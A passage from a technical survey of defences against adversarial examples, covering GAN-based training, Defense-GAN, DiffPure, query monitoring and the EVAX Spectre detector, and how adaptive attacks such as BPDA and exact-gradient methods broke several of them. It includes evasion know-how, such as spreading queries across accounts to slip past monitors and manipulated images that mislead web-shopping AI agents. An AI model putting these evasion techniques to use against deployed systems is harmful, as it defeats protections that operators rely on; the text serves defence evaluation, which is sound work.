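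The table shows accuracy under PGD with 40 steps. TRADES is another form of adversarial training.

| Longest perturbation allowed | Mądry and colleagues' training | TRADES | With the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.9% | 91.9% | 96.3% |
| 2.5 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 95.2% |

The last column may overstate the third network's robustness. All three networks were trained with a limit of 1.5. When it was raised to 2.5, the first two lost 14 and 22 points, but the third lost only one. Athalye and colleagues list a success rate that hardly rises with the limit as a warning sign of obscured gradients, so training with the generator may have led the third network to obscure its gradients. An attack that doesn't use gradients would help to test this, but Jalal and colleagues report only PGD, which does use them.

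One test used the generator's own attack against a classifier that sorts celebrity faces into men and women. Before the extra training, the classifier gave two different answers for 57% of the valid pairs that the attack found, compared with 22% afterwards. Training against generated pictures therefore made the attack less effective, but an attacker with this generator could still find many pairs that worked.

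### Defense-GAN

Purification leaves the classifier alone and cleans its input. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a Wasserstein GAN on ordinary pictures and replaced each input $x$ with the closest picture the generator can make:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2.$$

The classifier then receives $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. This assumes that a good generator can reproduce a digit but not the perturbation added to it.

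For example, suppose a generator turns a single number $z$ into the two-pixel picture $(z, 1-z)$. It can make the clean picture (0.7, 0.3). If an attacker adds 0.1 to both pixels, the input becomes (0.8, 0.4). The closest generated picture is still (0.7, 0.3), so the defence removes the perturbation. If the attacker instead adds 0.1 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.1 from the second, the input becomes (0.8, 0.2), which the generator can make exactly with $z = 0.8$, so the defence passes it on unchanged.

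With a real generator, finding $z^*$ requires a search. Defense-GAN runs 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points and keeps the best result, because a single search can get stuck on the wrong digit. In one test of 100-step searches under a black-box FGSM attack, accuracy was 53% with one starting point, 90% with ten and 95% with twenty. More steps help only up to a point, since a long search begins to reproduce the perturbation too. With ten starting points, accuracy under attack rose from 80% at 25 steps to 93% at 400, then fell to 91% at 1,600. The standard setting of 200 steps and ten starting points took about 0.7 seconds per picture.

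Samangouei and colleagues tested Defense-GAN on four MNIST classifiers against three white-box attacks, and accuracy stayed between 91.6% and 98.9%. The defence raised one classifier's accuracy under FGSM from 21.7% to 98.8%. Accuracy was lower on celebrity faces, which are harder to classify, at between 75% and 82% under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

These results already showed one of the warning signs. The classifier kept 98.8% accuracy under white-box FGSM, but only 93.1% or 91.4%, depending on the surrogate model, when perturbations of the same size were computed on a surrogate. An attacker with full access to the classifier and its defence should do at least as well as one who relies on a surrogate. The white-box attacks evidently failed because the gradient had to pass through 200 steps of the defence's own search.

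### How two teams broke Defense-GAN

Athalye and colleagues avoided that loop by searching the latent space directly:

$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier gets the picture wrong and $c$ sets the balance. The result is a picture close to the original that fools the classifier and that the generator can make exactly, like (0.8, 0.2) above. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return it unchanged. The search succeeded for every digit and needed perturbations only 1.46 times as long as those that fool an undefended classifier. Rejecting inputs that are far from anything the generator can make, which Samangouei and colleagues also propose, would not catch these pictures either, because their distance is zero.

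Against the real Defense-GAN, this attack failed. Its search is imperfect, so it often returned a slightly different picture that the classifier read correctly. The defence was better than its own theory because it did its job badly. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA. They ran the defence's search as usual to get a cleaned picture, computed the classifier's gradient there, and applied it to the input as if the search had changed nothing:

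$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})},$$

where $g$ is the purifier and $\hat{x}$ the current input. This reduced accuracy to 55% with perturbations of a Euclidean length up to about 4, the length of a change that turns 16 pixels from black to white. Defense-GAN was the defence that failed only partially.

Jalal and colleagues finished the job by allowing for the imperfect search. They looked for a latent vector whose picture fools the classifier even after a random nudge $\tau$ of length $\sigma$:

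$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[L\Big(f\Big(G(z) + \sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\Big), y\Big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z) - x\|_2 \le 4.$$

Each step averages over 100 nudges, so the attack ends in a region where neighbouring pictures also fool the classifier. It therefore still works when the defence returns a neighbour. Accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test digits fell to 3% with the settings that Athalye and colleagues had used for the defence. With the original settings of 200 steps and ten restarts, which give more variable results, the attack tried several values of $\sigma$ for each picture and reduced accuracy to 5%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) accordingly lists Defense-GAN as broken.

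Jalal and colleagues do not report having people check the images, so a few of these successful attacks may have actually changed the digit, but that could hardly account for a fall from above 90% to 3%.

Other purifiers replace the slow search with a network that repairs the picture in a single pass. *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN* (Jiang, Qiao and colleagues, 2019) trains two generators together, one that adds perturbations and one that removes them. An extra loss penalises any changes that remain after a picture passes through both. The repair generator raised accuracy on perturbed digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, but such a network is easier to attack than Defense-GAN because its gradient is simple to compute. Jalal and colleagues note that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already used gradients to defeat two similar repair networks, MagNet and APE-GAN.

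### Diffusion models as purifiers

GANs struggle to remove adversarial perturbations from detailed images. Nie and colleagues used StyleGAN2 to rebuild celebrity photographs before a classifier checked them for eyeglasses. When they optimised the latent vector until the rebuilt face matched the input, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 10.8%, because the rebuilt face also reproduced the perturbation. Accuracy was 75.0% when they used a trained encoder, which reproduces faces less exactly.

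Their own method, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model and never looks for a match. It first mixes the input $x_a$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x_a + \sqrt{1 - \alpha}\, \epsilon,$$

and then has the diffusion model remove the noise. The time $t^*$ determines $\alpha$ and therefore how much noise goes in. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and pixels on a scale from −1 to 1, the noise has a typical size of 0.32, about five times a perturbation of 8 brightness levels. The faint pattern disappears in the noise, while the outline of a cat survives. Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked pictures become statistically harder to tell apart as the noise increases. Too much noise, however, also removes the cat.

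On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy against a strong set of attacks that changed pixels by up to 8 brightness levels, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size without extra training data. It also kept 55.0% accuracy under spatial distortion, without training on any attacks. Nie and colleagues note that the defence is too slow for real-time use and cannot undo changes of colour. Three of the attacks in the SCOOTER study rely on such changes.

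The 70.6% figure depended on how well the attacker could compute gradients through the denoising, which applies a large network many times in a row. Ordinary methods run out of memory because they store the network's internal values at every step. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation for the gradient but gives only an approximate result. *DiffAttack* (2023), unrelated to the attack of the same name in SCOOTER, attributes the failure of earlier attacks to unusable gradients, memory limits and randomness.

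Du, Hill and Cai (2026) computed exact gradients in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. Their method saves only the image after each denoising step, then recomputes the steps one at a time from these images during backpropagation. Memory use therefore does not grow with the number of steps, but the computation takes about twice as long. The table shows how much the measured accuracy of the same defence on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack.

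| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| BPDA, treating the purifier as if it changed nothing | 86.1% |
| Approximate gradients from the adjoint method (Nie and colleagues) | 70.6% |
| *DiffAttack*, rescored by Du and colleagues | 61.6% |
| Exact gradients (Du and colleagues) | 42.8% |

DiffPure thus fell well below the adversarially trained network it had seemed to beat. Du and colleagues used 510 pictures, so chance can explain only a few points of the difference. In a test on just 100 ImageNet pictures, two classifiers had accuracies of 22% and 34% under exact gradients, compared with 40.9% and 44.4% in the original tests. The accuracy of an energy-based purifier fell from 49.8% under BPDA to 6.1%.

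Purification is random, so a picture that fools the defence once may not do so again. *DiffAttack* originally reported 46.9% accuracy under attack, and the figure rose to 61.6% when Du and colleagues purified each attacked picture 50 times and averaged the classifier's outputs. The averaged figure may overstate the protection of a service that purifies each upload only once, because an attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly. If the defence misreads a picture 30% of the time, averaging over 50 purifications will usually count it as correct, but an attacker who submits it five times has an 83% chance of at least one success.

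### Purifiers in 2025 and 2026

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA does so badly here. BPDA treats the purifier as if it changed nothing. That is a good approximation for blurring or JPEG compression, which hardly change a clean picture, but it fails for a diffusion model, which alters even clean pictures considerably. The study also found that purifiers mostly smooth the perturbation into something the classifier tolerates and seldom restore the original input.

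BPDA is still used because exact gradients take a lot of computation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA with EOT for its adaptive test, so its results probably overstate the protection. *NADD* (2026) compares a newer image purifier with older ones under BPDA, but also reports results under PGD with EOT, a more demanding test. *Keep It Real* (2025) notes that robustness claims have often been overstated for defences without strong, tailored tests, and names heavy computation as a major drawback of diffusion purifiers.

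Purifiers that need little computation remain easy to break. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages containing manipulated images. With JPEG compression, the agent's accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. With added random noise, accuracy was 39.6% and 12.1%, respectively. The adaptive test used only 60 pages, but the drops in accuracy are much larger than the uncertainty.

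Purification is not a promising defence against images that a GAN generates from scratch, because they contain no perturbation to remove. Adding noise and then removing it might turn an ambiguous digit into a clear one, but it could be the wrong digit.

### Monitoring queries

A service that attackers can only query can also monitor for attacks in progress. The monitor stores a compact fingerprint of each recent query and compares every new query with the stored ones. Ordinary customers mostly send different pictures, while an attacker estimating a gradient sends many near-copies of one picture, so the monitor can flag an account when too many of its queries are too similar.

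How well a monitor detects attacks by looking for near-copies among the queries depends on the attack. Zhao and colleagues' search, which sends thousands of versions of one digit, would be easy to detect. Near-copies make up about 69% of the queries in Kariyappa and colleagues' model-copying attack, but only 29% in Truong and colleagues' version and none in Nguyen and colleagues'. A monitor could instead check for queries that look unlike any real photograph, as generated ones may, but an attacker could respond by sending realistic pictures from Stable Diffusion. A transfer attack is prepared on another model, so it produces no series of queries for a monitor to detect.

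An attacker can also divide the queries among accounts. If a monitor examines each account separately, the attacker needs 100 accounts to hide 100 near-copies, sending one from each. Comparing queries across all accounts would defeat this, but the service would have to search every account's history for each upload. It would also have to avoid flagging innocent near-copies, such as successive frames of a video. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of a million honest queries produces 1,000 false alarms a day if those queries arrive daily, so the owner will be reluctant to block accounts automatically.

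Monitoring therefore does more to make attacks harder than to prevent them. Athalye and colleagues argue that a compelling threat model should at least allow the attacker to send queries, so evaluators still have to test the classifier behind the monitor as if the monitor had failed.

### EVAX

A defender can also use a GAN to generate attacks for training. *EVAX* (Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues, 2022) did this for a detector built into a computer's processor. The detector looks for attacks that exploit the methods the processor uses to save time. Spectre attacks, for example, exploit the way the processor predicts which instructions come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, those instructions may leave traces of secret data in the processor's memory cache before the processor detects the error.

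Existing protections slow the processor down even when nobody is attacking. InvisiSpec reduces performance by 27%, and fencing reduces it by 74%. EVAX turns the protection on only when its detector raises an alarm. The detector has to be quick, so it only computes a weighted sum of 145 counters and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. The counters record events such as cancelled memory reads.

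The training examples come from a class-conditional GAN:

1. The generator receives random numbers and an attack type, such as a variant of Spectre, and outputs a list of 145 counter values.
2. The discriminator, which has the same simple design as the detector, learns to accept only real examples with the correct attack type. It rejects generated examples and real ones with the wrong type.
3. After training, the generator produces many examples of every attack type and of harmless programs.
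4. The detector trains again on the real and generated examples together.

The class label benefits defenders and attackers alike, since each generated example comes with its type. To check that the label fits, Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues compare which counters rise together in generated and real examples. For each pair of counters, they multiply the two values at each moment and add up the products. If both counters read (1, 0, 1), the sum is 2. If the second reads (0, 1, 0) instead, the sum is 0. A generated Spectre example should have sums similar to those of a real one, even if its individual values differ. They began collecting generated examples only when the difference between the sums had become small.

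EVAX was tested on 1.2 million samples from automatic attack-writing tools that had not supplied any of its training data. It scored 0.985, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while PerSpectron, an earlier detector, scored 0.797. This comparison doesn't isolate the GAN's contribution, because PerSpectron also uses fewer counters (106). A more informative test used a 16-layer network, whose accuracy ranged from 57% to 90% with ordinary training and from 95% to 99% with the generated examples.

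They also removed each attack type from training in turn to test whether EVAX could detect it as a new attack. EVAX caught 99% of DRAMA samples and 98% of Medusa samples, while PerSpectron caught 38% of the Medusa samples. Three other attacks, MicroScope, Leaky Buddies and SMotherSpectre, leaked data before EVAX detected them. After training on these three, EVAX caught at least 99% of the samples of each.

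When EVAX switched the protections on and off, InvisiSpec's performance overhead fell from 27% to 1.26%, and that of fencing fell from 74% to 3.46%. These figures do not quite fit the published settings. Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues report about four false alarms per million instructions and say that each alarm keeps the protection on for a million instructions. The protection would then be on nearly all the time, unless the alarms cluster in a few programs. If each alarm kept it on for 10,000 instructions, a setting they also list, it would be on about 4% of the time. Fencing's overhead would then be about 3% (4% of 74%), close to the published figure. All of these results come from a simulated processor.

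The generated examples are lists of counter values and, like MalGAN's, are not programs. Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues regard this as a safety feature, because nobody can run the examples as attacks. It also means some examples may describe behaviour that no program could produce, though the low false-alarm rate suggests this did little harm.

The EVAX paper gives a plausible reason why evasion should be hard. A Spectre-type attack has to finish in the brief period before the processor notices its wrong guess, so an attacker who adds instructions as a disguise may run out of time. The paper reports that every attempt that escaped the hardened detector had also stopped leaking data. However, the evasive attacks it describes came from general-purpose tools or aimed to get past PerSpectron, so they were an easier test than attacks optimised against the finished EVAX detector would be.

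### What each defence costs and how it fared

The percentages in the last column are accuracy under attack unless the entry says otherwise.

| Defence | Attacks it covers | Cost | Result under an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Changes of the kind used in training | An attack on every training batch | 47% on CIFAR-10; 4.8% in another test, under spatial distortion |
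| Certified defence | Any change up to a proven size | Special training | The proof holds, but Song and colleagues' generated digits succeeded 87% to 89% of the time |
| Generator in the training loop | Small changes and pairs of generated pictures | A good generator and extra training | 96.3% on MNIST under PGD, possibly inflated; 22% of generated face pairs still got two answers |
| Defense-GAN | Perturbations that the generator cannot reproduce | About 0.7 seconds per picture | 3% to 5% on MNIST |
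| DiffPure | Small perturbations and distortions, but not colour changes | Many network passes per picture | 42.8% on CIFAR-10; 22% and 34% on ImageNet |
| JPEG compression | Faint patterns | 3 points of ordinary accuracy | 8.3% on web-shop pages |
| Query monitoring | Attacks that send many similar queries | Storing and comparing queries; false alarms | Attackers can vary their queries, spread them over accounts or send none |
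| EVAX | Attacks on the processor | 1.3% to 3.5% of speed, in simulation | Detection score of 0.985 against automatic tools that did not target it |
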